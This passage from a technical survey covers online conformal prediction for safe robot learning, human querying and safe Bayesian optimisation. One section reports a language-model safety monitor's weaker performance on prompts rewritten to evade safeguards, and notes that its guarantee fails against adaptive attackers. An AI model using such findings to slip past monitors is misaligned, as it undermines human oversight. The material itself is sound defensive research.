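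The long-run guarantee still holds in a weaker form. With a constant step size and a constant p, the average miss rate differs from α by at most (B + η/p)/(ηT), where B is the largest possible error. For B = 5 metres this is 15/T, compared with 11/T when every label arrives. Zhao and colleagues state the result as if it held for every run, but their proof averages over which labels arrive. Over 1,000 forecasts the bound is 1.5 percentage points, but a single run can exceed it because chance differences in which labels arrive typically move its miss rate by about two points.

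Larger steps also make the intervals less steady. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Amazon's share price with a 90 per cent coverage target, revealing a random tenth of the prices. At the largest step size they tried, dividing the step by p produced much wider intervals than not dividing it, with about the same coverage. With smaller steps, the intervals stayed narrow and coverage stayed close to the target.

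### Asking an expert who may change their mind

Zhao and colleagues built this update into ConformalDAgger, a method for robots that learn by imitating an expert. It extends DAgger (dataset aggregation), a standard method from 2011 in which an expert supplies the right action for situations the robot has reached, and engineers add these examples to the training data and retrain. ConformalDAgger puts an interval around each action the robot predicts. The interval should contain the action the expert would take, and the robot asks for help when the interval grows too wide.

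Labels also arrive when the expert steps in unasked, which happened with a probability of 0.2 per step in the main experiments. The real robot asked whenever the width exceeded a fixed limit, so p, the probability of getting a label, was 1 above the limit and 0.2 below it. With the drone's numbers, a miss would raise the threshold by 0.45 metres if the drone had asked, and by 2.25 metres if the expert had stepped in.

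The unprompted labels are essential because the robot doesn't ask for help when its interval is narrow. If nobody steps in either, no label arrives, so the threshold cannot move and the robot never asks again, however wrong it has become. If an unprompted label arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, the first one after a change takes five steps on average, compared with 100 steps at a probability of 0.01.

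In simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to the place an expert preferred. Partway through 15 rounds of use and retraining, the expert began to prefer a different place. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with three others:

- EnsembleDAgger asks when three separately trained policies disagree and a classifier also predicts that the robot's action differs from the expert's.
- SafeDAgger relies on the classifier alone.
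- LazyDAgger also starts from the classifier, but leaves the expert in control until the robot's action closely matches theirs.

In the round when the expert's behaviour changed, the share of steps on which the expert acted rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent under ConformalDAgger but stayed close to 30 per cent under EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the expert's action at most 40 per cent of the time, and the miss rate later settled near 20 per cent. EnsembleDAgger's miss rate peaked at 100 per cent and settled near 40 per cent, but these figures depend on the researchers' choice to set its interval at three standard deviations. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy was also closer to the expert's new behaviour. LazyDAgger needed more interventions than ConformalDAgger.

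The methods differed little when the expert's preference stayed the same or when only the robot's starting position changed. This makes sense because a new preference is a concept shift. The robot's surroundings look familiar, so three policies trained on the old demonstrations can make similar predictions that send the robot to the wrong place. Comparing those predictions with the expert's current actions reveals the change.

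The team then had a seven-joint robot arm wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. The robot learned from 50 demonstrations in which a person controlled it remotely and wiped in a straight line. The person then switched to a zigzag. After the switch, ConformalDAgger asked for much more help, while EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger asked for only slightly more. LazyDAgger asked for about as much help as ConformalDAgger in some trials but none in others, so it collected less data. After 25 trials and retraining, the ConformalDAgger policy produced a more distinct zigzag than the EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger policies. The researchers compared the paths by eye, so the test supports the simulation results but doesn't measure the size of the benefit.

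Zhao and colleagues used trial and error to set the width at which the robot asks for help, so that it asked a few questions before any change. The conformal guarantee does not determine this width. The simulated robot asked for help 70 to 80 per cent of the time from the first round when the width was half the chosen value, and could fail to detect its own uncertainty when the width was three times that value.

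The guarantee also does not ensure that the robot's own actions are equally safe, because the 10 per cent target covers all steps, including those on which the expert takes over. Suppose a robot asks for help on 40 per cent of steps and its intervals are always right on those steps. Its intervals could then be wrong on one in six of the steps where it acts alone, and the average error rate would still be 10 per cent.

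### What the system learns after a prediction

A drone may learn the outcome of every prediction, or of very few. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, compare online methods by the feedback they require. The main cases look like this for a drone:

| Feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Every label | The drone measures how far the wind pushed it on each flight |
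| A label only if the set was right | An operator taps the correct obstacle in a list of candidates, if it is there |
| Labels at random times | An inspector checks a random tenth of landings |
| Labels only on query | The drone learns whether a site was suitable only if it asks instead of deciding |

When labels arrive only for correct sets, an update that ignores this selection is badly biased. Every label the drone receives is a hit, so err(t) is always 0 and the threshold can only fall. In the wind example, a threshold of 1 metre would drop by 0.05 metres after each hit and reach zero after 20 hits. By then almost every interval would miss, but the drone would have recorded only hits.

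This bias is avoidable if the operator always taps the correct obstacle when it is on the list. No tap then means a miss, and the update can count it as one. But if the operator might have been busy, a missing tap doesn't show whether the correct obstacle was on the list. The opposite bias appears when labels arrive only after accidents, because the threshold can then only rise.

Random checks avoid both problems because hits and misses are equally likely to be seen. However, they work only if someone can observe the outcome after the drone has acted and learn what the right answer was.

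### Predicting or querying, but never both

Skalse and colleagues study this last case, where in each round the system either issues a prediction set or asks for the correct label. It therefore never learns whether the sets it issued contained the correct label. The researchers have in mind safety monitors for language models, where a classifier that needs little compute handles most user prompts unchecked and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model.

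Their method, online conformal prediction with queries (OCPQ), chooses among a few margins m between 0 and 1. The prediction set contains every label whose probability is within m of the highest. A margin of 0 gives only the top label (ties aside), and a margin of 1 gives all labels. The method rates each margin by a reward:

- 1 − m(1 − β) if the set contains the correct label
- 0 if it does not

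A query also earns 0. The user chooses β, the reward for returning every possible label. A high β makes large sets nearly as good as small ones, so the method tends to favor coverage over small sets.

The method keeps a running total Z(m) for every margin, starting at zero, and in each round does the following:

1. With probability ε, it queries. The label shows what reward R(m) each margin would have earned, and the method adds 1 − (1 − R(m))/ε to each total.
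2. Otherwise, it picks a margin at random, favouring those with high totals, and issues the set. It learns nothing, and adds 1 to every total.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and β = 0.75, and a query shows that the correct label's probability was 0.3 below the highest.

| Margin | Contains the label? | Reward | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | −9 |
| 0.4 | Yes | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.75 | −1.5 |

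If every round were like this one, the 0.4 margin's total would gain 1 in nine rounds out of ten and 0 in the tenth. The average is 0.9 per round, which equals its reward. The margin of 0 would gain an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 per round, which also equals its reward. The totals are therefore correct on average for every margin, including those the method has not used. This works because queries are timed at random, so a query is equally likely in any round, easy or hard.

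Each query uses up a round in which the system could have made a prediction, but too few queries make the totals noisy. To balance these, Skalse and colleagues set the query rate ε to T^(−1/3) for a run of T rounds, which means about 100 queries in 1,000 rounds and 10,000 in a million. The share of rounds used for queries falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent between those two run lengths.

With this rate and a suitable learning rate, they prove that the method's expected total reward falls short of the best single margin's by at most

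T^(2/3) × (2√(ln M) + 1)

where M is the number of margins. This shortfall is called regret. It leads to a coverage guarantee by a short argument. A margin of 1 always contains the correct label, so it earns β in every round, and the best margin earns at least βT in total. The method therefore earns at least βT minus its regret. Since no round earns more than 1, the number of rounds with a correct set must be at least that large too. Dividing by T gives

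expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3)

With six margins and β = 0.9, this guarantees 86 per cent coverage over a million rounds, but only 53 per cent over 1,000. Part of the loss comes from counting each query as a miss. This counting rule is stricter than the average in ConformalDAgger, since a system cannot offset errors in its own predictions by asking often. For a single run, a related bound guarantees coverage of at least 78 per cent over a million rounds with 95 per cent probability, but gives no guarantee over 1,000 rounds.

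The proof holds for any sequence of inputs and labels that is fixed in advance. It doesn't cover an attacker who changes tactics after seeing how the monitor responds, or a drone whose decision today affects which street it sees tomorrow. When a system collects its own data, its decisions usually affect what it sees next, as the drone's do.

### Shifted images and rewritten prompts

Skalse and colleagues first tested OCPQ on image classifiers given images unlike their training data, such as handwritten digits from another collection or photographs with added corruption. Coverage stayed above the proven bound and above the classifier's accuracy. It was often higher than β, so the sets were larger than necessary. A version that estimates its coverage from the queries and adjusts β came closer to the target, especially on the harder image sets. In another test, the images became corrupted after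 the first 10,000 of 30,000. Performance dropped at first but recovered quickly, and coverage stayed above the bound.

In the second set of tests, the classifier labelled each prompt to a language model as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. It had trained only on ordinary prompts. On a separate test set, it correctly labelled 79 per cent of ordinary prompts and 59 per cent of prompts rewritten to evade a safeguard. OCPQ then ran separately on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 rewritten ones, querying about 5 per cent of each.

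The rewritten prompts required larger sets for the same coverage. With β = 0.75, increasing the number of margins from 8 to 64 cut the average set from 5.75 labels to 2.99, while coverage fell from 78 to 72 per cent. Coverage at 64 margins was still much higher than the proven bound of 48 per cent. But a set of three labels may contain both "safe" and a risk category, in which case a monitor can't use it to decide between them.

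The researchers compared OCPQ with the adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès, which receives the correct label after every prediction. As expected, the adaptive method gave smaller sets at the same coverage, but the gap was small considering that OCPQ received only about one label in twenty. The test was easier than the conditions the theory covers because the prompts came in random order within each group, so the classifier faced difficult prompts but no change in difficulty during the run.

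### When choosing the queries can help

OCPQ queries at random, so it does not use the main idea of active learning. Skalse and colleagues also analysed a version that varies the query probability from round to round, for example by asking more often about difficult inputs. They conclude that this cannot improve on a fixed rate in their worst-case setting.

Dividing by the query probability ε gives a rarely queried round a large effect on the totals when a query does occur, which makes the totals noisy. The regret bound grows with the sum of 1/ε over all rounds. With a budget of 100 queries in 1,000 rounds, a fixed rate of 0.1 gives a sum of 10,000. Querying half the rounds with probability 0.18 and the other half with probability 0.02 would use the same number of queries on average but raise the sum to about 27,800.

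This proves less than the conclusion suggests. For a given budget, a fixed rate has the best upper bound on regret, but an adaptive rule's actual regret could still be lower than its bound. A separate result shows that no method can make worst-case regret grow more slowly than T^(2/3), unless β = 1 and returning every label is already optimal. Adaptive querying therefore cannot improve the worst-case growth rate, but it may reduce regret by a constant factor or do well on particular data. On synthetic data, a more general algorithm that solves an optimisation problem each round to decide when to query had consistently lower regret than OCPQ, but was much slower.

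Skalse and colleagues say only that adaptive querying may help when the data have "some exploitable structure". For active learning, this must mean at least that something visible before the query indicates where a label would be useful. For example, a drone's model might be uncertain about shiny roofs, and its errors might also be concentrated there. The pattern must also last, so that a label for one shiny roof helps the model predict the next. The betting method of Xu and colleagues could save labels by choosing which ones to request because its inputs were independent draws from one distribution, which keeps such patterns stable.

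In the worst case, targeted querying does worse than querying at a fixed rate. The drone learns to ask about shiny roofs, but its errors shift to lawns, where its model is confident. If it queries lawns with probability 0.02, it needs 50 lawns on average to get the first label, compared with 10 at a fixed rate of 0.1. This delay is a reason to keep a minimum query rate everywhere and use the remaining queries on doubtful cases. Estimated totals remain correct on average as long as the system divides each queried result by the query probability it actually used.

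A minimum query rate matters for learning, but it does little to prevent bad actions. At a fixed rate of 0.1, OCPQ doesn't query nine in ten doubtful cases, and for those it can only return a larger prediction set. A drone that must decide whether to land can't act on a set that contains both options. Its operator needs extra queries on doubtful cases for safety, even where they add nothing to the guarantee.

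### Acting, clarifying or handing over control

So far a query has meant one kind of request, but people can help in different ways. A drone may be unable to identify which door the customer meant, or it may identify the door but be unable to land there in the wind. A person can resolve the first problem with one sentence, but has to take the controls to resolve the second. A recording of what they do can then be used to improve the drone's flying.

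Yuan and colleagues' method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, distinguishes these cases. Before acting, the robot draws ten possible action sequences from its policy. A learned world model predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the predicted results in words. The same kind of model then chooses among the descriptions as in a multiple-choice test, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal calibration turns its probabilities into a prediction set, and the set determines what happens:

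- If it contains a single action, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains more than one option, the robot asks the user what they meant and then repeats the check.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take control.

Like KnowNo, the calibration scores a whole task by its worst step, but the prediction set must contain every acceptable option, not just one. If a user asks the robot to insert a block and either of two holes would be acceptable, a set with only one of them counts as an error. This prevents the robot from guessing between them. The guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what the actions would do.

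Vision-language models are often overconfident, and conformal prediction can correct for this only by enlarging its prediction sets, which leads to needless questions. Yuan and colleagues therefore first ask the model to list what the user might have meant and how likely each meaning is. They then ask how well each action fits each meaning, and average the results. Suppose a user asks for a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten action sequences put it in the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model strongly favors that hole. After listing the possibility that the user is left-handed, it gives some probability to "none of the above".

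The team calibrated on 80 tasks, half of them with ambiguous instructions, and aimed for 85 per cent coverage. In simulation and on two tasks with a real robot arm, their approach reached that coverage with fewer needless questions than two other ways of getting probabilities from the model. Each test set had only 40 cases, so the measured coverage could be off by five or six percentage points by chance.

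They then compared how much human help the robot needed. The table gives the share of steps in which a person intervened. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over whenever they see fit.

| Task | Policy steering | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup (real robot) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Inserting a block (real robot) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulation) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

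EnsembleDAgger asks for help when its policies propose different movements, even if all of them would succeed. Policy steering avoids these requests by comparing the results of the movements. Yuan and colleagues also retrained the robot on a fixed amount of intervention data. Its success rate on ambiguous instructions then rose by a further 15 percentage points (three more successes in 20 trials) on both real tasks. The robot proposes different actions after retraining, so the team calibrates again using new labelled tasks.

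The intervention rates depend on how one counts human effort. Yuan and colleagues count a clarifying question as a single step because answering is easier than controlling a robot. In a 200-step task, one question would add 0.005 to the rate. If reading and answering it took as long as 20 steps, it would add 0.1, more than the difference in intervention rates on either real task. However, the rate for HG-DAgger leaves out the effort of constantly watching the robot.

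A clarification also produces less data than an intervention, because it shows what one user wanted but not how to move the arm. The double benefit of a query is therefore greatest when the robot hands over control, which is also the kind of help that takes the most human effort.

### Operator workload

None of the guarantees above limits how many questions a person has to answer in an hour. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each drone makes one decision a minute and asks the operator about a tenth of its decisions. The operator then gets 120 questions an hour, which take the whole hour to answer at 30 seconds each.

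Requests also come in bursts when drones ask in response to uncertainty, because a change that affects one drone often affects all of them at once. If a change in the weather raised the query rate to 60 per cent, as the change of expert did in the ConformalDAgger simulation, the same fleet would need six operators. Asking at a fixed random rate spreads the work more evenly, but the rate cannot respond to the change.

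Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* that too many requests, or requests at bad moments, frustrate operators and can lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop responding properly to alerts. Too few requests can leave operators unsure what the robot is doing, so they are slower to help when it matters. They add that the quality of help varies, because novices may not understand the robot well enough to guide it and even experts may choose the wrong moment.

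Jiang and colleagues propose predicting whether help would be useful before requesting it. They trained an alert policy on records of a robot exploring tunnels, with operators who could suggest a new route. The model learns when to alert and also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make on its own and how much it would make after an intervention. They report that the policy improved exploration and cut unnecessary alerts, both in simulation and in a study with real users. It helped novices without worsening experts' performance.

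The policy has no conformal guarantee. It also counts an intervention as helpful if the robot explored new ground afterwards, though the robot might have done so anyway. When an action could injure someone, low predicted usefulness is a poor reason not to ask for help. If the operator is unlikely to help in time, the drone should take a conservative action instead of proceeding alone.

### Slow, missing and wrong answers

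Zhao and colleagues assume that a person always answers when the robot asks. Skalse and colleagues allow for delayed answers, as long as the delay has a known maximum. If answers can take up to eight rounds, the operator runs eight copies of OCPQ in rotation, so that each copy has its answer before its next turn. The regret bound grows with the cube root of the delay, so a delay of eight rounds doubles it. In the million-round example, guaranteed coverage would fall from 86 to about 83 per cent.

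Missing answers do more harm when their frequency depends on the situation. Suppose half of a drone's flights are in calm weather and half in storms, and the drone always asks its operator. The operator answers every question in calm weather but only half of those in storms. If the software's updates are calculated as if every question gets an answer, they give storms half the weight they should have. The miss rate could then settle at 2 per cent in calm weather and 26 per cent in storms. The average would be 10 per cent among answered questions but 14 per cent overall. To correct this, the updates should use the real probability of an answer in each kind of weather, which someone has to estimate.

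An operator's wrong answers can push the threshold in either direction, because the update controls how often the prediction set excludes the operator's answer, not how often it excludes the true one. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong and always fall outside the prediction set, the update counts them as misses and widens the sets. With a 10 per cent target, the true miss rate would fall to about 5 per cent, which is safe but makes the sets wider than necessary.

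The danger is that an operator who sees the drone's suggestion will approve it out of habit. If tired operators approve 30 per cent of wrong predictions, the update settles at a true miss rate of about 14 per cent, while the recorded rate is 10 per cent. Showing the operator the picture before the drone's suggestion could reduce this error. So could having a second person check a random sample of answers, although that adds to the workload.

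## Exploring under a limit on the long-run rate of violations

If a fleet's drones have carried only one-kilogram parcels, the operator can learn how they handle 1.5 kilograms only by trying it, and the first flight may go wrong. Model-based methods for such trials aim to prevent every violation, but they need strong assumptions about how the outcome depends on the setting. Conformal methods need much weaker assumptions but allow violations up to a chosen rate.

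### How SafeOpt enlarges a safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known model-based method, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It searches for the best value of a setting, such as a parcel weight or a flying speed, while trying to test only safe values. They evaluated it on synthetic data, film recommendations and therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord.

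Safety depends on an unknown constraint function q(x), which is zero or more when the setting x is safe. For the drone, let q be the clearance in metres beyond the required distance from obstacles. The operator must know at least one safe setting to start from. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, describe a version with separate models for safety and performance, which repeats these steps:

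1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far, and compute the interval mean(x) ± β × standard deviation(x) for every setting.
2. Mark a setting as safe if the lower end of its interval for q is at least zero. The starting settings always count as safe.
3. Among the safe settings, keep those that might perform best and those that might enlarge the safe set if a test there went well.
4. Test the one with the largest standard deviation.

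Suppose a one-kilogram parcel leaves 1 metre of spare clearance, measurements are exact, and the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²) with weights in kilograms. With β = 2, the safe set extends up to 1.33 kilograms. If a test at that weight leaves 0.9 metres, the set grows to about 1.7 kilograms. Each safe result near the edge of the set lets the drone test a slightly heavier parcel.

The multiplier β has to reflect how sharply q can vary. SafeOpt assumes that q is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, with weights a(i) and centres x(i), and that its norm is at most some known number B. The norm comes from

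norm² = Σ a(i) a(j) k(x(i), x(j))

summed over all pairs of centres. Functions that vary more, or more abruptly, have larger norms. If measurements are exact, β = B is enough to rule out violations. If they contain normal noise with standard deviation σ, SafeOpt uses

β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 − ln δ)

where γ is the most information that the tests so far could have given about q. The probability of even one violation in the whole run is then at most δ. With B = 2, σ = 0.1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, β is 3.2.

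### When the assumed bound is wrong

Suppose the true norm is 2 but the operator sets B = 1. After the first flight, SafeOpt would mark parcels of up to 1.59 kilograms as safe. A function with norm 2 that fits that flight can fall to −0.52 at this weight, so the drone could pass half a metre too close to an obstacle on a test marked safe. With B = 5, the safe limit would be 1.14 kilograms, and the drone would learn slowly. According to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), setting B too high can even end exploration early.

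B is hard to choose well because it depends on the function the operator is trying to discover. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that there is no known way to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge, and concludes that nobody can currently ensure that methods relying on it are safe in practice. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the required β with a rule of thumb, so those implementations have no theoretical guarantee, even if they work well.

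One response is to estimate the norm from the data, as *PACSBO* (2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* do. Engineers then don't have to guess a bound, but data from the safe region can't by themselves rule out a sudden drop just outside it. Fiedler and colleagues instead base safety on a Lipschitz constant L, the most that q can change per unit of the setting. (The original SafeOpt needed L as well as B.) If clearance falls by at most 2 metres per extra kilogram and measurements are off by at most 0.1 metres, a reading of 1 metre at one kilogram means that every parcel up to 1 + (1 − 0.1)/2 = 1.45 kilograms is safe. Their algorithm, LoSBO, still uses a Gaussian process to decide what to test, but a poor model only makes the search less efficient. An engineer can sometimes defend a value of L from the physics of the machine, which is rarely possible for B.

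### Changing the interval after each result

Zhang and colleagues give up the aim of no violations. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, keeps SafeOpt's four steps but adjusts β as results arrive, using a form of the online update that moved the drone's wind threshold. The operator fixes the number of trials T and the tolerated violation rate α. The method keeps a running total e, which starts below 1 and changes after each trial:

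e(t+1) = e(t) + η(err(t) − a)

Here err(t) is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and a is an internal target slightly below α. The total determines β. If e is between 0 and 1, β is the multiplier that would give an interval with probability e under a normal distribution. The next table shows the effect on the drone after its first flight with a one-kilogram parcel.

| Running total e | β | Heaviest parcel marked safe |
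|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 | any weight |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.76 kg |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 1.40 kg |
| 1 or more | infinite | 1 kg (the starting parcel) |

With α = 0.05, T = 1,000, η = 2 and a starting total of e = 0.9, the internal target is 0.049. If the first test is safe, e falls to 0.80 and the safe set widens. If it is unsafe, e rises to 2.80 and the drone carries only the one-kilogram parcel for the next 19 flights. By then e has dropped below 1, and the drone may try a heavier parcel.

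The limit on violations follows from this forced retreat. Adding up the updates gives

number of violations = (e(T+1) − e(1))/η + Ta

A violation can happen only while e is below 1, so e can never reach 1 + η(1 − a). Zhang and colleagues choose a so that putting this ceiling into the formula gives exactly Tα:

a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − e(1))/η) / (T − 1)

The 1,000 flights in the example therefore include fewer than 50 violations. This guarantee does not depend on the Gaussian process, the kernel or the shape of q. A bad model makes the search inefficient, but it cannot raise the violation rate above α. The guarantee does require a starting setting that stays safe, because the drone must be able to return to it.

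The paper states the result for any α above zero, but the proof also requires the internal target a to be positive, which means Tα must be greater than 1. If a were not positive, safe trials would not lower e, and the upper bound on e would no longer hold. Over 1,000 trials, α must therefore exceed 0.001, and the method cannot guarantee zero violations.

The total e also has no lower limit. After 900 safe flights in a row it would be about −87, and β would have been zero for a long time, so the drone would rely on the model's best guess with no margin. If conditions then changed, the update would allow up to 47 consecutive violations before forcing a retreat. In practice the Gaussian process would learn from the failures and probably stop the drone sooner, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that. Early bursts of violations are less of a concern, since the same formula allows at most five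 in the first 100 flights.

### Allowing for noisy measurements

If sensors are noisy, an unsafe flight can look safe, and the update then misses it. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a trial as unsafe whenever the measured q is below a positive margin ω. They choose ω so that noise raises a measurement by that much with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). With probability at least 1 − δ, the update then counts every true violation, and the true violation rate is at most α.

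With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 metres, δ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the margin is 0.39 metres. Every flight with a measured clearance below this margin, including many safe flights, counts against the allowance, so the drone explores less.

The user needs an upper bound on how often large errors occur. The paper gives a way to estimate one from recorded sensor errors, but the number of recorded errors needed grows quickly with T. In this example, the margin depends on errors that occur about once in 20,000 measurements. By the paper's formula, bounding their frequency with 95 per cent confidence would take about 570 million recorded errors. For long runs, the user would have to assume a noise distribution instead.

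### Tests against SafeOpt

The main simulation in the 2023 paper used a single setting and a constraint function with a known norm of 1.69. The researchers ran both methods with the correct kernel and with one that made the function look smoother than it was, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

SafeOpt's theoretical guarantee held when the kernel was correct and B was large enough. It had no violations in 20 trials, and the best setting it found reached about 83 per cent of the maximum possible performance. SAFE-BOCP, with α = 0.1, was allowed two violations in 20 trials and reached 84.5 per cent, a small gain. With the wrong kernel or too small a B, SafeOpt's violation rate rose above 10 per cent, while SAFE-BOCP's stayed below 10 per cent in every case.

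In a longer test of 50 trials, with the wrong kernel and a violation limit of α = 0.3, SAFE-BOCP reached 97.5 per cent of the best possible performance by trial 20. SafeOpt reached 94.5 per cent by trial 25, but more than 30 per cent of its trials had been unsafe by then. That share later fell below 30 per cent as SafeOpt settled on safe settings.

With noisy measurements and the correct kernel, both methods met their targets and performed within 5 per cent of each other. With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met the limit only when the noise was large, because its formula for β then widened the intervals enough to compensate for the error in the model. The same pattern appeared in a simulated chemical reactor.

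The film test was closer to real use because nobody knew the true norm. The system recommended 100 films to each of ten users, and a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as a violation. SafeOpt, with a guess of B = 3, made unsafe recommendations although its target was zero violations. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe recommendations within each limit the researchers set.

These tests show that SafeOpt's guarantee is fragile and that the online update's guarantee holds. They provide less evidence about safety at the lower failure rates an operator of dangerous machines would want, because the simulations allowed between 10 and 30 per cent of trials to fail.

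### Comparing a trial with an outcome nobody observes

Safety is sometimes judged against what would have happened otherwise. A new medicine may be acceptable only if patients do about as well on it as they would have on the standard one, but each patient takes only one of the two. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends SAFE-BOCP to this case.

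They use split conformal prediction to replace the missing outcome with a cautious estimate. From records of the standard treatment, they calibrate an upper limit U that the standard outcome exceeds with a probability of at most e (in this method, e is this error rate, not the running total). The constraint becomes

q = Y − U + ω

where Y is the measured outcome of the new treatment and ω is the shortfall the user will tolerate. If the calibration records come from different patients or a different policy, the method weights the scores to match.

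Suppose a new landing routine is allowed to leave at most 0.2 metres less clearance than the usual one. On one flight it leaves 1.8 metres. The model predicts that the usual routine would have left 1.5 metres in the same wind, and calibration adds 0.4, so U = 1.9 and q = 1.9 − 1.8 = 0.1. This is within the limit, so the update counts the landing as safe. If the usual routine would have left 2.1 metres, the true shortfall was 0.3 and the update missed a violation.

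The user's limit α must cover both the violations that the update counts, at rate a, and those that slip through because U was too low, at rate e. Avery and colleagues combine them as

a + e − ae ≤ α, which gives a ≤ (α − e)/(1 − e)

With α = 0.05 and e = 0.01, the online update must use a target of a = 0.0404. Comparing with several standard treatments lowers this target quickly. With four estimated outcomes at e = 0.01 each, a falls to about 0.01.

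The term ae avoids counting a trial twice when both errors occur together, but its size is right only if the errors are independent. If they never occur together, the total is a + e = 0.0504, slightly over the limit. Setting a = α − e = 0.04 removes the assumption and lowers a only slightly. A larger problem is that the theorem guarantees a 95 per cent chance of safety on each trial, while the online update controls only the average over the run.

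The tests required the outcome that is normally missing. A chemical simulator could compute it, and for film recommendations the team chose five users who had already rated all the films in question. The recommendation system had to suggest less popular films without ratings falling too far below those of a popular one. With α = 0.1 and e = 0.01, unconstrained Bayesian optimisation had a violation rate far above the limit, while the new method stayed below it. Because U is deliberately high, only a few of the violations the new method counted were real, so it explored less than a version that knew the missing outcome.

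In further tests, noisier data or a worse model of the standard outcome made the system return to the standard treatment more often, but the violation rate stayed within the limit. The rate exceeded the limit when the weights were wrong, for example when the calibration cases no longer resembled the new ones. If conditions drift slowly, Avery and colleagues suggest giving the standard treatment on every second trial to keep the calibration data current, which halves the number of new trials.

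### Adjusting the decision itself

SAFE-BOCP adjusts an interval, and the interval determines which settings the system may try. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, skip the interval and adjust how boldly the system acts. For a drone with a speed limit s, the rule is

s(t+1) = s(t) + η(α − loss(t))

where the loss lies between 0 and 1. If a violation counts as 1, α = 0.05 and η = 2 metres per second, each violation lowers the speed limit by 1.9 metres per second and each safe step raises it by 0.1.

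The advantage is that the drone changes its behaviour only in response to errors that affect the outcome. If it badly misjudges where a distant pedestrian is going but passes nobody closely, it doesn't slow down. A method that keeps prediction sets accurate for everyone in view would widen all the sets after such an error, and might leave the drone no path.

The guarantee needs one assumption, which the paper calls being eventually safe. There must be some speed s₀ such that, whenever the limit stays at or below s₀ for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most α. The average loss after t steps is then at most

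α + ((s(1) − s₀)/η + K)/t

With a starting limit of 10 metres per second, s₀ = 2 and K = 5, the extra term is 9/t, so the bound is 14 per cent after 100 steps and 5.9 per cent after 1,000. Allowing K steps is realistic because a fast drone can't slow down immediately. In some settings, though, no speed is safe, because even a hovering drone can be hit.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a busy junction among pedestrians recorded on video. The rule changed how strongly the robot avoided people to keep its average distance from the nearest person at 2 metres or more. The comparison method used the adaptive update of Gibbs and Candès to build prediction sets around the pedestrians, then planned a path outside those sets.

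| Planner | Time to goal (s) | Closest distance (m) | Average distance (m) | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 | 0.16 | 4.1 | yes |
| Prediction sets, fastest version | 24.7 | 0.79 | 4.8 | yes |
| Adjusted caution, η = 50 | 20.0 | 0.61 | 3.3 | yes |
| Adjusted caution, η = 1,000 | 16.2 | 1.27 | 3.6 | no |
| Always very cautious | never arrived | 2.27 | 6.3 | no |

Adjusting caution directly got the robot across faster than using prediction sets, and it avoided collisions at the three larger step sizes. But every planner in the table kept an average distance of more than 2 metres, even the one that ignored people. The step size, rather than the guarantee, therefore separated the safe runs from those with collisions. The test used only one video, with one start and one goal. The recorded pedestrians couldn't react to the robot, and some collisions in the prediction-set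 runs happened because people walked into it after it had stopped.

A limit on the average suits the paper's second example better. A robot picks items off a conveyor belt, and faster belts cause more failed grasps. The target was a failure rate of at most 5 per cent. In 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, the rule did as well as a controller that knew the true failure rates in advance. A standard learning algorithm that maximised successful grasps picked up more items but exceeded the limit. In a third simulation, of share trading, the rule kept losses at the chosen level even when the forecasts were worse than having none, although trading on those forecasts remained unprofitable.

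### Safe exploration with a learned model of motion

The methods so far treat each trial as a single choice, but a robot learning to move makes hundreds of choices in a row, and each one affects the next. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) combines exploration with a safety check at every step. The robot starts with an approximate model of its own motion and a small set of safely collected data, and learns what the model leaves out.

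At the start of each episode, the method draws one version of the missing part at random from those that fit the data (Thompson sampling), and a planner then acts as if that version were true. The draws differ widely where the robot has little data, so it takes different paths in different episodes. The paper calls this optimistic exploration.

A filter then changes the planned action as little as necessary to keep the robot safe. It uses a barrier function h, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, and requires that

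predicted h(next) − (1 − γ) × h(now) ≥ S

The number γ limits how fast the robot may approach the edge, and S is a conformal threshold on the model's error in predicting the left-hand side. If h is now 2 and γ = 0.5, its next value must be at least 1. With S = 0.3, the filter accepts only actions for which the model predicts at least 1.3. After each step the robot compares the prediction with what happened, and the adaptive update changes the error level that sets S.

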